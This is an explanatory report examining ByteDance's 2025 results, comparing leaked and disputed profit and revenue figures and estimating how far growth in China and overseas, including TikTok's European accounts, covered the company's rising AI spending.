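# ByteDance's 2025 revenue growth and how far it paid for the company's AI spending

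## ByteDance's business and the figures reported in April 2026

ByteDance is a Chinese internet company based in Beijing. Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded it in 2012, and it owns two of the world's most popular short-video apps, Douyin (for mainland China) and TikTok (for most other countries). The company is not publicly traded and does not publish group-wide accounts. In April 2026, several Chinese news outlets reported growth rates for its 2025 results, citing unnamed sources. They reported that revenue had grown fast, especially outside China, while net profit (what remains after all costs and gains) had fallen by more than 70%. The outlets attributed the fall to spending on artificial intelligence. How far revenue growth paid for that spending depends on what the company sells and what each reported number measures.

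### What ByteDance sells

According to 虎嗅网's *字节跳动2026上半年收入1200亿美元，增速30%，赶超腾讯阿里* (2026), an essay on a Chinese business site, ByteDance's revenue in China comes mainly from advertising, e-commerce and local services. Advertisers pay Douyin to show their videos to the users most likely to respond. Merchants sell goods in the app through short videos, live streams and shop pages, and pay a commission on each sale. Local services work the same way, except that users buy a restaurant deal or hotel night in the app and redeem it in person. Douyin also earns money when viewers buy virtual gifts for live-stream performers, who split the proceeds with the platform.

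These business lines overlap. A merchant with a shop on Douyin often buys advertising there too, so money from a single shop can count as advertising or e-commerce, depending on who is counting. ByteDance publishes no breakdown, so any split from outsiders is an estimate.

Abroad, the company sells advertising and live-stream gifts on TikTok and runs TikTok Shop, the marketplace inside the app. Douyin remains the largest source of revenue, and TikTok accounts for the great majority of overseas revenue (revenue from outside mainland China), according to 董's *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*, published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. TikTok Shop entered Japan and Latin America in 2025 and had 400 million active consumers that year, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance’s global e-commerce push lifts revenue as AI costs mount*. In January 2026 ByteDance sold 80% of TikTok's American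 data-security business to a US-controlled joint venture, but 董 reported that it kept the part of the American operation that brings in the revenue.

ByteDance also develops its own language and video models. Its cloud arm, Volcano Engine, sells other companies access to them, along with ordinary cloud services. ByteDance keeps most of its models closed, so business customers mainly have to use them through its own cloud. Its best-known AI products are the Doubao chatbot, one of the most popular AI apps in China, and the video generator Seedance. Doubao Work, a paid subscription for professionals, launched in June 2026, so it contributed nothing to the 2025 results. The company is also leaving some older businesses. In March 2026 it agreed to sell its games unit, Moonton, to Savvy Games Group of Saudi Arabia for more than $6 billion, according to CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges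 over 70% as AI spending surges* (2026).

### From a $100 sale to a profit

Suppose that somebody buys a jacket on TikTok Shop for $100. (The other amounts in this example are round numbers for illustration. ByteDance's real rates differ by country and product.)

The full $100 counts towards gross merchandise value (GMV), the total value of goods sold through a shopping platform, but most of it goes to the seller. If TikTok keeps $6 as commission, and the seller also paid it $4 for the advertisement that brought the buyer in, TikTok's revenue, the money it earns for its own services, is $10. The take rate, the share of GMV that the platform keeps as revenue, is then 6% without the seller's advertising and 10% with it. A platform with enormous GMV can therefore have fairly modest revenue. If its GMV grows by 70%, its revenue from the shop grows by 70% only if the take rate stays the same.

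To earn that $10, TikTok spends $6 on running costs such as staff, marketing, payment handling and vouchers for buyers. It also buys $5 worth of servers. That $5 is capital expenditure, which is money spent on assets that last for years, such as chips, servers and data centres. Accountants spread this expense over the years the assets should last. If the servers should last for five years, they charge $1 a year, and this yearly charge is called depreciation. Costs for the first year are therefore $7, and operating profit, which is revenue minus the costs of running the business, is $3. In cash, though, $11 has gone out and only $10 has come in. A company can therefore report a healthy operating profit while it spends heavily on new assets, because much of that spending will be deducted from profits in later years.

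Margin is profit as a percentage of revenue, so the operating margin on the jacket is 30%. Net profit is operating profit adjusted for items that have little to do with selling jackets: interest, tax, currency gains and losses, and changes in the value of what the company owes its investors. If interest and tax come to $1, net profit is $2, a net margin of 20%. If the book value of a debt to investors also rises by $1.50 during the year, net profit drops to 50 cents, a fall of 75%, even though TikTok sold the same jacket at the same price and with the same running costs.

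Similarly, revenue surged at TikTok's Irish company in 2025, but currency movements left the company with a pretax loss of $203.4 million, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok’s Irish arm cuts headcount by 600 as legal provisions rise* (2026).

### How figures for the group reach the public

Nearly every group figure in circulation for ByteDance comes from people who have seen the numbers and talk to reporters anonymously, while listed rivals such as Tencent and Alibaba publish accounts every quarter. Bloomberg's *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (December 2025) cites sources who asked for anonymity "to discuss private financials". The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*, which covers the first half of 2026, cites three people with knowledge of the results.

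Readers have no document to check such figures against, and often cannot tell which kind of profit the source meant. The figures can differ greatly. Bloomberg's sources expected a profit of roughly $50 billion for 2025, while the reports in April 2026 implied about a fifth of that.

The exceptions are local subsidiaries that have to file accounts where they operate. TikTok's main UK company files group accounts with Companies House, the British company register (*TIKTOK INFORMATION TECHNOLOGIES UK LIMITED*). According to The Brussels Times' *TikTok's European division posts its first profit* (2026), this company's revenue rose by about 46% to $9.2 billion in 2025, and it made an operating profit of almost $452 million after a $485 million operating loss the year before. Its operating margin was about 5%, in a year when it also set aside more than $1 billion for legal cases and fines.

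These accounts are the firmest evidence available on TikTok's growth, but they cover a small part of ByteDance's business. The Brussels Times describes the company they cover as serving the UK and the European Union, while 凤凰网's *TikTok欧洲和拉美营收91亿美元，首次盈利* (2026), a Chinese digest of a Forbes article, adds Latin America. The company's revenue is just under 5% of ByteDance's, which press reports put at between $186 billion and about $200 billion. The accounts exclude Douyin, and the only figures for the whole group come from unnamed sources.

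### The April figures

On Monday 20 April 2026 a set of growth rates and shares for 2025 appeared in the Chinese press within a few hours. These are the April figures:

| Measure | 2025 compared with 2024 |
|---|---|
| Domestic revenue (mainland China) | up about 20% |
| Overseas revenue (everywhere else) | up nearly 50% |
| Overseas share of total revenue | from 25% to over 30% |
| TikTok Shop GMV | up nearly 70% |
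| Net profit | down more than 70% |

The first three lines are roughly consistent with each other, though that doesn't show they are correct. Take 2024 revenue as 100, of which 25 came from overseas. The domestic 75 grows by 20% to 90 and the overseas 25 grows by 50% to 37.5, which makes the overseas share 29.4%. At those growth rates, the share passes 30% only if it started above about 25.5%. Rounding is enough to explain the difference. Li (2026) gave the 2024 share as "roughly 25 percent" in the China Daily article *ByteDance's overseas revenue surges, but profits hit by AI spending*, and the business news service Yicai gave the 2025 share simply as 30%.

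All five figures appeared in 36Kr, a technology news site whose English edition is KrASIA, and in Securities Times, a financial newspaper. KrASIA attributes them to "sources familiar with the matter" and says a ByteDance representative had not responded to 36Kr's request for comment by the time of publication. CnTechPost repeats the five figures from Securities Times.

Jiemian, a news site based in Shanghai, relied on one "person familiar with the matter". The English version of its article, *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges* (Yang), leaves out the GMV figure, but TechNode's summary of the Chinese original includes it. ByteDance did not comment to Jiemian either. Yicai published the revenue and profit figures in a news flash at 14:17 that day (Yicai, 2026) and credited "sources", though its longer article mentions a single source. The financial magazine Caixin followed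 at 19:22 with the two revenue growth rates, the overseas share and the fall in profit.

The five outlets are probably repeating one report rather than independently confirming it. Where they give the same measure, their rounded numbers are practically identical. Most use almost the same words to place the AI spending in the third and fourth quarters, and most call TikTok's e-commerce the main driver of overseas growth or one of the main ones. Separate sources tend to differ in details, such as a different rounding, a result for a single quarter or a sum in dollars, but the five outlets show no such differences.

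News outlets calculated the dollar estimates for 2025 profit that circulated afterwards themselves. In *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment*, written for Yicai, Lv (2026) applied the reported fall to a 2024 net profit of $33 billion and got about $9 billion. The South China Morning Post did the same calculation and got around $10 billion, according to *ByteDance's 2025 net income could fall by up to 70%*, a second-hand digest from Index.vn.

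However, the outlets were not simply copying one another. Somebody evidently spoke to Yicai, because its source offered opinions that the other reports lack, such as that investment in computing power is a ticket to the "endgame" of AI. Most likely, several reporters heard from the same person, or from people with the same document. That document may have been something ByteDance sent to its investors, since 36Kr and Jiemian also reported that the company had told shareholders to expect higher spending on technology in 2026, which a shareholder would know. This is a guess, and no outlet described the document or the person.

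Caixin's *ByteDance’s Profit Plunges 70% on Aggressive AI Spending* (2026) says that ByteDance "disclosed the operational data for 2025 on Monday", but the next sentence credits the overseas share to "sources with knowledge of the matter". The magazine's news digest of the following day, *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026), repeats the word "disclosed".

The other reports make it very unlikely that ByteDance published its results, which would have made the figures far more solid than a leak. Lv wrote on the same Monday that ByteDance had not officially confirmed the figures. The company gave no comment to 36Kr or Jiemian, which would be strange on the day of an announcement, and none of the other outlets mentions a statement or a publication. China Daily, which had the numbers by 13:52, credited them only to "domestic media reports", and Semafor's *ByteDance profit falls on AI spending* (2026)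 also credited Chinese media. "Disclosed" is most likely loose wording for what sources had told reporters. An authorised but unattributable briefing would also fit both of Caixin's sentences, and nothing in the coverage rules it out.

A later report gives some support to one of the April figures, the overseas share. Five months afterwards, The Information reported on the first half of 2026 and, as relayed by 董, cited a person with knowledge of the results who put that share at 25% in 2024 and about 30% in 2025. This person may be a different source from the one in April.

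The same report put 2025 net profit at $42 billion, up 27%, which is harder to reconcile with the 70% fall described in the April reports. Within a day of those reports, Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, disputed the cause of the fall. According to The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending*, he treated the 70% as a figure under international accounting standards and did not call it false.

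## Three readings of the 2025 results

There are three main explanations for ByteDance's 2025 profit. The sources behind the April figures say that the company spent more on AI than its growth brought in. Li Liang says that the business earned more than in 2024 and that the fall in net profit largely reflects accounting items. The Information's report of September 2026 suggests that growth covered the spending in 2025 but no longer did in 2026.

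Revenue growth covers a rise in spending if the added revenue, minus its own costs, is at least as large as the added spending. Suppose a company has revenue of $100 and costs of $80, for a profit of $20. The next year, revenue grows by 29%, the rate 董 relayed for ByteDance in 2025, and ordinary costs grow at the same rate. Revenue is now $129 and ordinary costs are $103.20, which leaves $25.80. The company can spend up to $5.80 more on AI before its profit falls below $20. If it spends $4 more, profit still rises to $21.80, though the margin drops from 20% to about 17%.

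### AI spending exceeded what growth brought in

The people who spoke to 36Kr, Jiemian and Yicai in April said that ByteDance's revenue was growing quickly. The person who spoke to Yang of Jiemian added that TikTok's e-commerce was helping profitability as well as overseas expansion. They said profit fell because ByteDance had raised its AI spending very sharply in the third and fourth quarters, by more than the growth could make up for.

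Yang's source said the money went on AI chips, model development and computing infrastructure. The infrastructure is used for training, in which a company builds a model by running huge amounts of data through it, and for inference, in which the finished model answers users. A company pays for training each time it builds a new model, but inference costs rise with use, so a popular chatbot like Doubao costs more to run as people ask it more questions, whether or not they pay. Semafor reported that China's technology companies, facing growing competition at home, have put more emphasis on gaining users. For an AI product, more users raise computing bills immediately, while the revenue may come much later.

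According to Lv's article for Yicai, ByteDance's reported investments include liquid-cooled server cabinets that each support 64 to 128 graphics processors (the chips that do most AI computing), a training cluster that can support tens of thousands of those processors, and work on optical chips.

Staff are another large cost. ByteDance has hired a leading researcher behind DeepSeek's R1 model, a 17-year Google veteran and one of the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to index.vn. In the fourth quarter of 2025 it also began testing a virtual share scheme tied to its large-model business. By April 2026 the company was buying some of these shares back at $13.08 each, 30.8% more than the $10 at which it had granted them, CnTechPost reported.

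Of these costs, salaries, electricity and rented computing power reduce profit at once, while servers reduce it gradually through yearly depreciation. The April explanation is therefore most convincing if much of the second-half spending went on costs like staff and rented computing. Lv's source listed research and development among the costs that had reduced profit, along with computing power and construction.

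The same source said the lower profit was acceptable because companies must spend on computing power to stay in the AI race. It saw big swings in the results of leading technology companies as a sign of this spending. It said ByteDance had a "computing power deficit", caused by rising computing bills, pressure to keep its staff and changes in the technology itself, and needed new, fast-growing businesses to make up for it.

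Whether the AI spending is worthwhile depends on how much AI eventually earns. Liang Rubo, ByteDance's chief executive, told staff early in 2026 that AI was a bigger opportunity than the personal computer or the web, according to Lv. If he is right, one poor year matters little, and a company that cuts spending to protect profit may never catch up.

The analysts in Yang's article similarly said that China's leading internet companies are accepting weaker returns for now to compete with foreign rivals. Yang puts each American technology giant's 2025 AI spending at more than $70 billion, higher than that of any single Chinese company.

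ByteDance's sale of its games unit, Moonton, also fits this reading. CnTechPost describes the sale as part of an effort to recoup funds and counter rising chip prices. ByteDance would have less need to do this if its growth could easily pay for its AI plans, although it may have wanted to leave the games business anyway.

### Growth covered the spending, and the fall is largely accounting

Li Liang, the Douyin Group vice-president, answered the April reports in a post. He is the only named person in the coverage to comment on what caused the fall in profit. Three English-language accounts of his post agree on its central claim, that ByteDance's revenue and profit both grew in 2025 if certain accounting items are excluded. They differ on the rest of his explanation.

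| | The Standard | Caixin | index.vn |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the fall in net profit reflects | Rising investment in new businesses, and also changes in preferred shares and option costs | Mainly changes in preferred shares and option costs | Accounting standards that include employee option costs |
| Operating margin in the second half of 2025 | Fell, but less steeply than reported | Dipped slightly | Fell "slightly" |
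| Why operating margin fell | Slower growth in Douyin e-commerce, and rising investment in new businesses | Slower growth in domestic e-commerce, and rising investment in new businesses | Mainly slower growth in Douyin e-commerce, while investment in new areas continued |

Li concedes the most in The Standard's version, which gives both investment and accounting as explanations for the fall. Caixin's version gives accounting as the main cause. The index.vn account does not mention preferred shares.

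However, the difference between The Standard and Caixin matters less than it seems. Both report Li as saying that profit grew once he left out preferred shares and option costs. If that is true, and net profit still fell by 70%, then those two items must account for the whole fall. Investment in new businesses may have stopped profit from growing faster, but it can't have caused the drop. But Li may have meant operating profit, in which case tax, interest or currency losses could also explain some of the fall.

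Both items can reduce net profit without any cash leaving the company. Investors who hold convertible redeemable preferred shares can turn them into ordinary shares or sell them back to the company. Because the company may have to buy them back, accountants often book them as a debt at their current value. This debt grows when the company becomes more valuable, so net profit can be very poor even in a year when the business does very well.

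Employee share options give staff the right to buy shares at a fixed price. The company records their value as a cost, although it pays in shares. Adjusted profit here means profit excluding both this cost and the changes in preferred shares. Li essentially claims that adjusted profit rose while net profit fell.

Li and the April sources were also talking about different margins. CnTechPost, citing Securities Times, reported a notable contraction in net margin, which includes changes in the value of preferred shares. Li was talking about operating margin, which excludes those changes, so net margin could have fallen steeply while operating margin fell only slightly. His claim that profit grew is also consistent with a lower operating margin, because total profit can still rise if revenue grows fast enough.

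Li attributed the lower operating margin to a slowdown in Douyin's e-commerce and to investment in new businesses. The slowdown has nothing to do with AI spending, but the investment probably includes AI, although Li doesn't use the word in any of the three accounts. He therefore accepted that new ventures were costing more, but maintained that profit had grown.

Other leaks give his position some support. On 19 December 2025, Bloomberg's sources said that ByteDance had already passed its internal target for the year, and they expected a profit of roughly $50 billion. The company must have done most of its second-half spending by then. The Information later reported a lower figure, $42 billion, which still implies growth.

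### Growth covered the spending in 2025 but not in 2026

Nobody has argued for this reading under that name. It combines the figures in The Information's September report with the Chinese commentary on them.

IT之家's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's summary of a report, puts ByteDance's 2025 growth at 29% for revenue and 27% for net profit. The two grew at almost the same pace, so growth seems to have paid for whatever ByteDance spent on AI that year. In the first half of 2026, revenue grew by about 30% but net profit fell by a single-digit percentage, which The Information linked to higher AI investment.

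Net margins show the same break. *因加大AI投入，报道称字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), cites earlier reporting by The Information that put the net margin at 26% for 2023 and 21% for 2024. It gives about 16.7% for the first half of 2026 and describes a continuous decline, but includes no margin for 2025. A 2025 profit of $42 billion on revenue of about $200 billion is a margin of 21%, the same as in 2024. On these figures, the margin held steady in 2025 and fell afterwards.

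董 described the drop in the first half of 2026 as rare in recent years, which would be odd if the company's profit had fallen by 70% the year before. IT之家 and 观察者网 also leave out the April profit figure, as does *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%*, a short item in the Hong Kong Economic Journal (信報財經新聞). 观察者网 repeats the April revenue figures, so its writers evidently knew of those reports. None of these articles explains how both profit figures could be true.

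The commentary gives reasons why the balance might have changed in 2026. The essay on 虎嗅网 says that advertising, e-commerce and local services are all growing more slowly in China, because the supply of new users and viewing time is running out and consumers are under pressure. It argues that ByteDance can keep growing quickly only by expanding abroad, where TikTok has room to catch up with Meta in advertising and Amazon in e-commerce, especially now that the agreement over its American business has removed an obstacle.

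ByteDance has chosen an expensive way to develop AI. According to 董, Zhang Yiming told an internal meeting in July 2026 that the company would not use distillation, meaning it would not train its models on the output of leading American ones. He accepted that this might leave ByteDance behind its Chinese rivals for a while. Several of them, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had recently released open models that came close to the best in coding and agent tasks and cost far less than the main American models. 虎嗅网 explains the refusal as a wish not to let other companies limit what ByteDance's models can do. If ByteDance keeps to this policy, it will have to go on paying for its own research while customers can get capable models cheaply elsewhere.

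ByteDance hopes to earn back some of what it spends on AI. IT之家, citing a person who spoke to The Information, reported that the company wanted to use the popularity of Seedance, its video model, to bring in more AI and cloud revenue. ByteDance is also designing its own inference chips.

The company has also recently borrowed about $30 billion from banks, its largest loan to date. 虎嗅网 says the loan is for AI, 董 expects part of it to fund AI infrastructure, and IT之家 says only that it may support AI investment. If 虎嗅网 is right, ByteDance is now paying for some of its AI expansion with debt. But profitable companies borrow for many reasons, and Chinese competitors are raising money too. Alibaba was seeking about $10 billion from a share sale for AI infrastructure at around the same time.

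### Where the readings part

The disagreement comes down to five questions:

- Where did the added revenue come from? A new dollar from an established business such as Douyin advertising probably leaves more to spend on AI than a new dollar from a market that ByteDance is still building up. The April sources and 虎嗅网 both stress growth abroad, while Li blamed part of the pressure on margins on a slowdown at home.

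- How much of the growth was TikTok Shop's? Most of the April reports gave it much of the credit for growth abroad, and Yang's source thought that TikTok's e-commerce had helped profitability too. What ByteDance gained, though, depends on its take rate, and on how much it spent on vouchers, marketing and delivery to win the sales.

- What does the 70% fall measure? Li's explanation requires a very large accounting loss, whereas the April sources blamed AI spending. The two can also overlap. If ByteDance books the virtual share scheme for its large-model business as an option cost, then a profit figure without option costs also leaves out part of what the company pays for AI.

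- How much did AI cost, and how much of that cost reached profit in 2025? In the example of the company with $100 of revenue, AI costs would have to rise by $19.80, almost a fifth of the previous year's revenue, to cut profit by 70%. With any rise below $5.80, profit would have grown, as Li and The Information's sources say it did.

- Is the position getting worse? If ByteDance made only about $9 billion in 2025, as Lv estimated, then it earned more than twice as much in the first six months of 2026 alone, which looks like a recovery. If it made $42 billion, the same six months look like the start of a decline. Li's remark that operating margin slipped in the second half of 2025 leaves open the possibility that the decline had already begun by then.

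## Where the added revenue came from

Overseas revenue grew more than twice as fast as domestic revenue in 2025, but China still added more dollars. At the April growth rates, ByteDance took in about $23 billion more in China than in 2024, and about $19 billion more everywhere else. China probably supplied a little over half of the new revenue, which readers could easily miss in reports that correctly describe rapid growth abroad.

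### From growth rates to dollars

ByteDance's revenue rose 29% in 2024 to $155 billion, according to Jing Daily's *TikTok drives ByteDance’s 29% growth while China business slows*. The Information, citing a person with knowledge of the company's finances, put overseas revenue that year at $39 billion. That was a quarter of the total, the highest share on record, and the remaining $116 billion or so came from China.

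Total growth is the average of the growth rates inside and outside China, weighted by starting revenue. China started with three quarters of the revenue and grew by 20%, which adds 15 percentage points to total growth. The other quarter grew by 50%, which adds 12.5 points. Total growth is then 27.5%, and revenue comes to about $198 billion. China adds more because its lower growth rate applies to three times as much revenue.

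The Information's September 2026 report, as relayed by 董, allows a second calculation. It put 2025 revenue at about $200 billion, up 29%, with about 30% of the total from overseas.

| | 2024 | 2025, from the April growth rates | 2025, from The Information's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $116.3bn | $139.5bn (up $23.3bn) | $140bn (up $24bn) |
| Overseas | $38.8bn | $58.1bn (up $19.4bn) | $60bn (up $21bn) |
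| Total | $155bn | $197.6bn (up $42.6bn) | $200bn (up $45bn) |

The two columns for 2025 are close, and both show China adding more revenue than overseas markets. The April reports put overseas growth at nearly 50%, but a rise from $39 billion to $60 billion is about 54%.

The April figures are also inconsistent with each other. They include an overseas share of revenue of over 30%, but growth of 20% in China and 50% overseas would raise that share to only 29.4%. If revenue in China grew by 20%, overseas revenue must have grown by more than 54% for its share to pass 30%. If overseas revenue grew by 50%, revenue in China must have grown by less than 17%.

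Rounding can just about explain the gap, because the reported 2024 figures of $39 billion and $155 billion are consistent with a starting share of up to 25.6%. Caixin also gave domestic growth as "nearly 20%", which narrows the gap slightly. Overseas growth was probably between 48% and 55%.

China's lead in dollars is fairly narrow. If overseas revenue made up 31% of $200 billion instead of 30%, it would have grown by $23 billion and China's by only $22 billion. That share would fit "over 30%", but it would mean overseas revenue grew by almost 60%, far more than "nearly 50%".

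Overseas growth was also slower than in 2024, when revenue abroad rose by 63%, according to The Information. That rate and total growth of 29% imply 2023 revenue of about $24 billion overseas and $96 billion in China. So in 2024 revenue in China grew by about 20%, adding $20 billion, while overseas markets added $15 billion. In 2025 revenue in China again grew by about 20%, and overseas revenue added more dollars than in 2024 because its slower growth came from a larger base.

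Part of the 2025 increase came from growth that had already happened during 2024. Osawa and Yang reported in *TikTok Maintains Solid First-Half Revenue Growth Despite U.S. Ban Threat* that overseas revenue was about $17 billion in the first half of 2024, which leaves about $22 billion for the second half. If overseas revenue had stayed at $22 billion every six months, it would have reached $44 billion in 2025, 13% more than in 2024. That accounts for about $5 billion of the $19 billion increase, though holiday shopping and advertising probably lift revenue somewhat in every second half.

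### The $186 billion figure began as a target

Some sources give ByteDance's 2025 revenue as $186 billion, 20% more than in 2024. This can't be right if the April growth rates, 20% in China and 50% overseas, are even roughly right. With a total of $186 billion and 20% growth in China, overseas revenue would also have grown by only 20%. If overseas revenue grew by 50%, revenue in China would have grown by only 10%.

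Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates ByteDance's 2025 revenue at $186 billion, with domestic revenue up nearly 20% and overseas revenue up nearly 50%.

The $186 billion figure was originally a target. In May 2025, KrASIA's *ByteDance targets 20% revenue growth in 2025* gave it as the company's goal for the year, just short of the $187 billion that forecasters then expected of Meta. EMARKETER's *TikTok drives ByteDance to within $1 billion of Meta in 2025* credited the same figure to Bloomberg and described it as the revenue ByteDance expected. In December, Wong and Lee (2025) of Bloomberg still called it a target in *TikTok owner ByteDance on track for US$50b profit in 2025* and wrote that it was unclear how much revenue had actually grown. By August 2026, 凤凰网's digest of the Forbes article was giving $186 billion as ByteDance's reported revenue for the previous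 year. Most likely somebody had mistaken the target for the outcome.

Revenue in the first half of 2025 also points to a higher total. BNN Bloomberg's *TikTok owner ByteDance sets valuation at over US$330 billion as revenue grows* (2025) reported more than $43 billion in the first quarter and about $48 billion in the second, roughly $91 billion in all. To reach $186 billion for the year, ByteDance would have needed to average $47.5 billion in the remaining two quarters, slightly less than in the second quarter. That would be strange for a company growing by 20% or more, especially since the biggest shopping festivals fall in the fourth quarter. To reach $200 billion, it needed to average $54.5 billion.

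The Information's later reporting supports the half-year figure. It put revenue for the first half of 2026 at about $120 billion, up about 30%, which implies about $92 billion for the first half of 2025.

Second-quarter revenue rose 25%, so growth in the other three quarters must have averaged about 30% for the year's revenue to reach $200 billion, up 29%. That is slightly hard to reconcile with Li Liang's statement that Douyin's e-commerce slowed in the second half. Faster growth abroad could have made up for the slowdown, but nobody has published revenue for the third or fourth quarter.

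Exchange rates may have shifted all of these figures a little. ByteDance earns yuan in China and dozens of other currencies abroad, and the April growth rates didn't specify a currency. If the domestic growth rate was in yuan and the overseas one in dollars, a yuan about 3% weaker on average than in 2024 would fully explain the mismatch with the 30% share. If both were in the same currency, the choice of currency can't explain the mismatch, because converting from yuan to dollars would change domestic and overseas revenue by the same proportion. The currency loss that The Irish Times reported at TikTok's Irish company is weak evidence of how much exchange rates changed revenue.

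### Growth in China

The best available breakdown of ByteDance's growth in China is an outside estimate from the essay on 虎嗅网. The essay puts 2025 growth in Douyin's e-commerce GMV at nearly 30% and in its local services GMV at 50%. From these figures and total domestic growth of about 20%, the author infers that advertising revenue grew by 10% to 20%.

The reasoning is sensible, but the top of that range is too high. If e-commerce and local services both grew faster than 20%, and total domestic revenue grew by 20%, then advertising must have grown by less than 20%. How much less depends on the size of each business. If, for illustration, advertising made up 70% of domestic revenue in 2024, e-commerce 25% and local services 5%, then e-commerce growth of 30% would add 7.5 percentage points to total growth, and local services growth of 50% would add 2.5. Advertising would have to grow by about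 14% to add the other 10.

In this example, advertising grows more slowly than the other two businesses but still brings in half of the new revenue, about $12 billion of the $23 billion. E-commerce adds about $9 billion and local services $3 billion. Local services grows by far the fastest, but it is too small to matter much to the group's revenue.

The example assumes that revenue grew in line with GMV, which may be wrong. According to the essay, Douyin pushed harder into local services while China's food delivery companies were fighting for customers. A platform may lower its commission or hand out vouchers to win orders in such a fight, and revenue then grows more slowly than GMV.

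The essay's three businesses also exclude live-stream gifts. Sacra estimates that live broadcasting brings in roughly 26% of ByteDance's revenue, although it doesn't separate China from the rest of the world. If viewers in China spent little more on gifts than the year before, advertising and commissions must have grown faster than assumed in the essay.

Other reports suggest that advertising was the weak part of the business, at least in the first half of the year. In May 2025, KrASIA mentioned slowing demand for advertising on Douyin. In December, Wong and Lee wrote that Douyin was struggling with weak consumption and advertising spending across China, and that ByteDance was relying more on TikTok for growth.

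Li instead pointed to slower e-commerce in the second half, according to Caixin. This is compatible with GMV growth of nearly 30% for the full year, which could have been, say, 35% in the first half and 25% in the second. It is also consistent with the reports of weak advertising, because a merchant whose sales slow down has less reason to pay for more promotion.

Even so, domestic revenue grew 20% from a base of $116 billion, adding about $23 billion. Douyin's growth had slowed, but ByteDance still gained more new revenue in China than from TikTok and its other businesses abroad.

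### The United States

American revenue is the largest part of ByteDance's overseas revenue and the hardest to check. Sacra estimates that TikTok earned $27 billion in the United States in 2024, about 69% of all overseas revenue. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, puts the American share of ByteDance's revenue at about 15%, which would be about $23 billion in 2024. However, its split differs slightly from The Information's, with China at about 70% of revenue that year rather than 75%.

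In 2025, as the sale of TikTok's American business was being settled, The Information wrote that the American company would probably rank second only to Meta in revenue among social media firms, well ahead of Snap, Pinterest, X and Reddit.

TikTok's American growth rate for 2025 isn't public. If American revenue started at $27 billion and grew by 50%, like overseas revenue overall, it rose by $13.5 billion, or about 70% of the growth abroad. At 30%, it rose by only about $8 billion, and TikTok's other markets would have had to nearly double their revenue for the overseas total to grow by 50%. That seems unlikely, given TikTok's results in Europe. The claim of nearly 50% growth abroad therefore depends heavily on American revenue that can't be checked in public accounts.

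### What TikTok's UK accounts add

TikTok's main UK company does file accounts. Music Business Worldwide's *In key markets outside the US, TikTok’s revenues soared 75% to $4.6bn* (2024) covers the 2023 accounts and gives the most detailed description of the company's territory. The company and its subsidiaries run TikTok in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). They also collect revenue from Brazil, Mexico and a few other places. South China Morning Post's *TikTok’s 2023 revenue rises 75%* (2024) adds Africa to the list. Other ByteDance companies run TikTok in the United States, South-East Asia and Australia.

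| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.6bn | $4.57bn | $6.3bn | $9.2bn |
| Growth | | 75% | 38% | 46% |
| Operating profit or loss | –$512m | –$1.37bn | –$485m | $452m |
| Operating margin | –20% | –30% | –8% | 5% |

The 2024 revenue figure of $6.3 billion comes from EMARKETER's *TikTok non-US revenues surge 38% despite headwinds*, which took it from Forbes. It fits the later accounts, because the 45.7% growth that 凤凰网 reported for 2025 would raise it to $9.18 billion. This explains why some outlets give 2025 revenue as $9.1 billion and others as $9.2 billion. 凤凰网 also compares the 2025 figure with $4.5 billion "a few years" earlier. That is the 2023 figure, and mistaking it for the 2024 one would make revenue appear to have doubled in a year.

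The UK company's 46% growth is close to the nearly 50% reported for all overseas markets, which makes the April claim more believable. But the UK company earned only about 16% of overseas revenue and added $2.9 billion of the $19 billion overseas increase. It also isn't a reliable guide to the other markets. In 2024 its revenue grew by 38% while overseas revenue as a whole grew by 63%, so TikTok's other markets must have grown by almost 70%. For the April growth rate to be right, growth in those markets must have slowed to about 51% in 2025 while the UK company's growth sped up.

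Some of the company's growth may be a currency effect. The reported figures are in dollars, but most of its customers pay in euros, pounds and other local currencies. If those currencies averaged 4% higher against the dollar in 2025 than in 2024, growth at constant exchange rates was about 40%.

The Brussels Times credits a surge in users for the higher revenue. In earlier years, user growth explained only part of the increase. According to Music Business Worldwide, TikTok had 150 million monthly users in the EU between February and July 2024, 12% more than a year before. The UK company's revenue grew by 38% that year, so revenue per user must have risen by roughly 23%, though this estimate is imprecise because the company's territory is larger than the EU. TikTok said that online sales and streaming helped in 2025, and both bring in more money from existing users.

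### How much of a new dollar is left over

The same accounts give some idea of how much new overseas revenue is left after costs. Between 2024 and 2025 the UK company's revenue rose by $2.9 billion and its operating result improved by $937 million, so about 32 cents of every added dollar reached operating profit. Revenue rose by 46% and costs by about 29%. In 2023, by contrast, revenue grew by 75%, but the direct cost of providing the service grew by 86% and administrative expenses more than tripled, mostly because of legal provisions.

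Legal costs make the underlying improvement hard to measure. The company set aside just over $1 billion for legal matters in 2023, and The Brussels Times reported a reserve of more than $1 billion in the 2025 accounts, which TikTok linked to European fines that it is contesting. Without these costs, the operating margin would have been about –8% in 2023 and, if the whole reserve was a cost in 2025, about 16% that year. Part of the reserve may date from earlier years, in which case the 2025 figure would be lower.

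The UK figures suggest that growth abroad can pay for a fair amount of new investment. If each dollar of the $19 billion in added overseas revenue had produced 32 cents of extra operating profit, the total would have been about $6 billion. This figure is only a rough guide, because the UK company was moving from loss to profit, when margins tend to improve fastest, and newer shopping markets may still be losing money. A subsidiary's profit also depends on what the rest of the group charges it for technology and services, so some of the cost of running TikTok in Europe, or some of the profit, may appear in another ByteDance company's accounts.

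## How much of the overseas growth came from TikTok Shop

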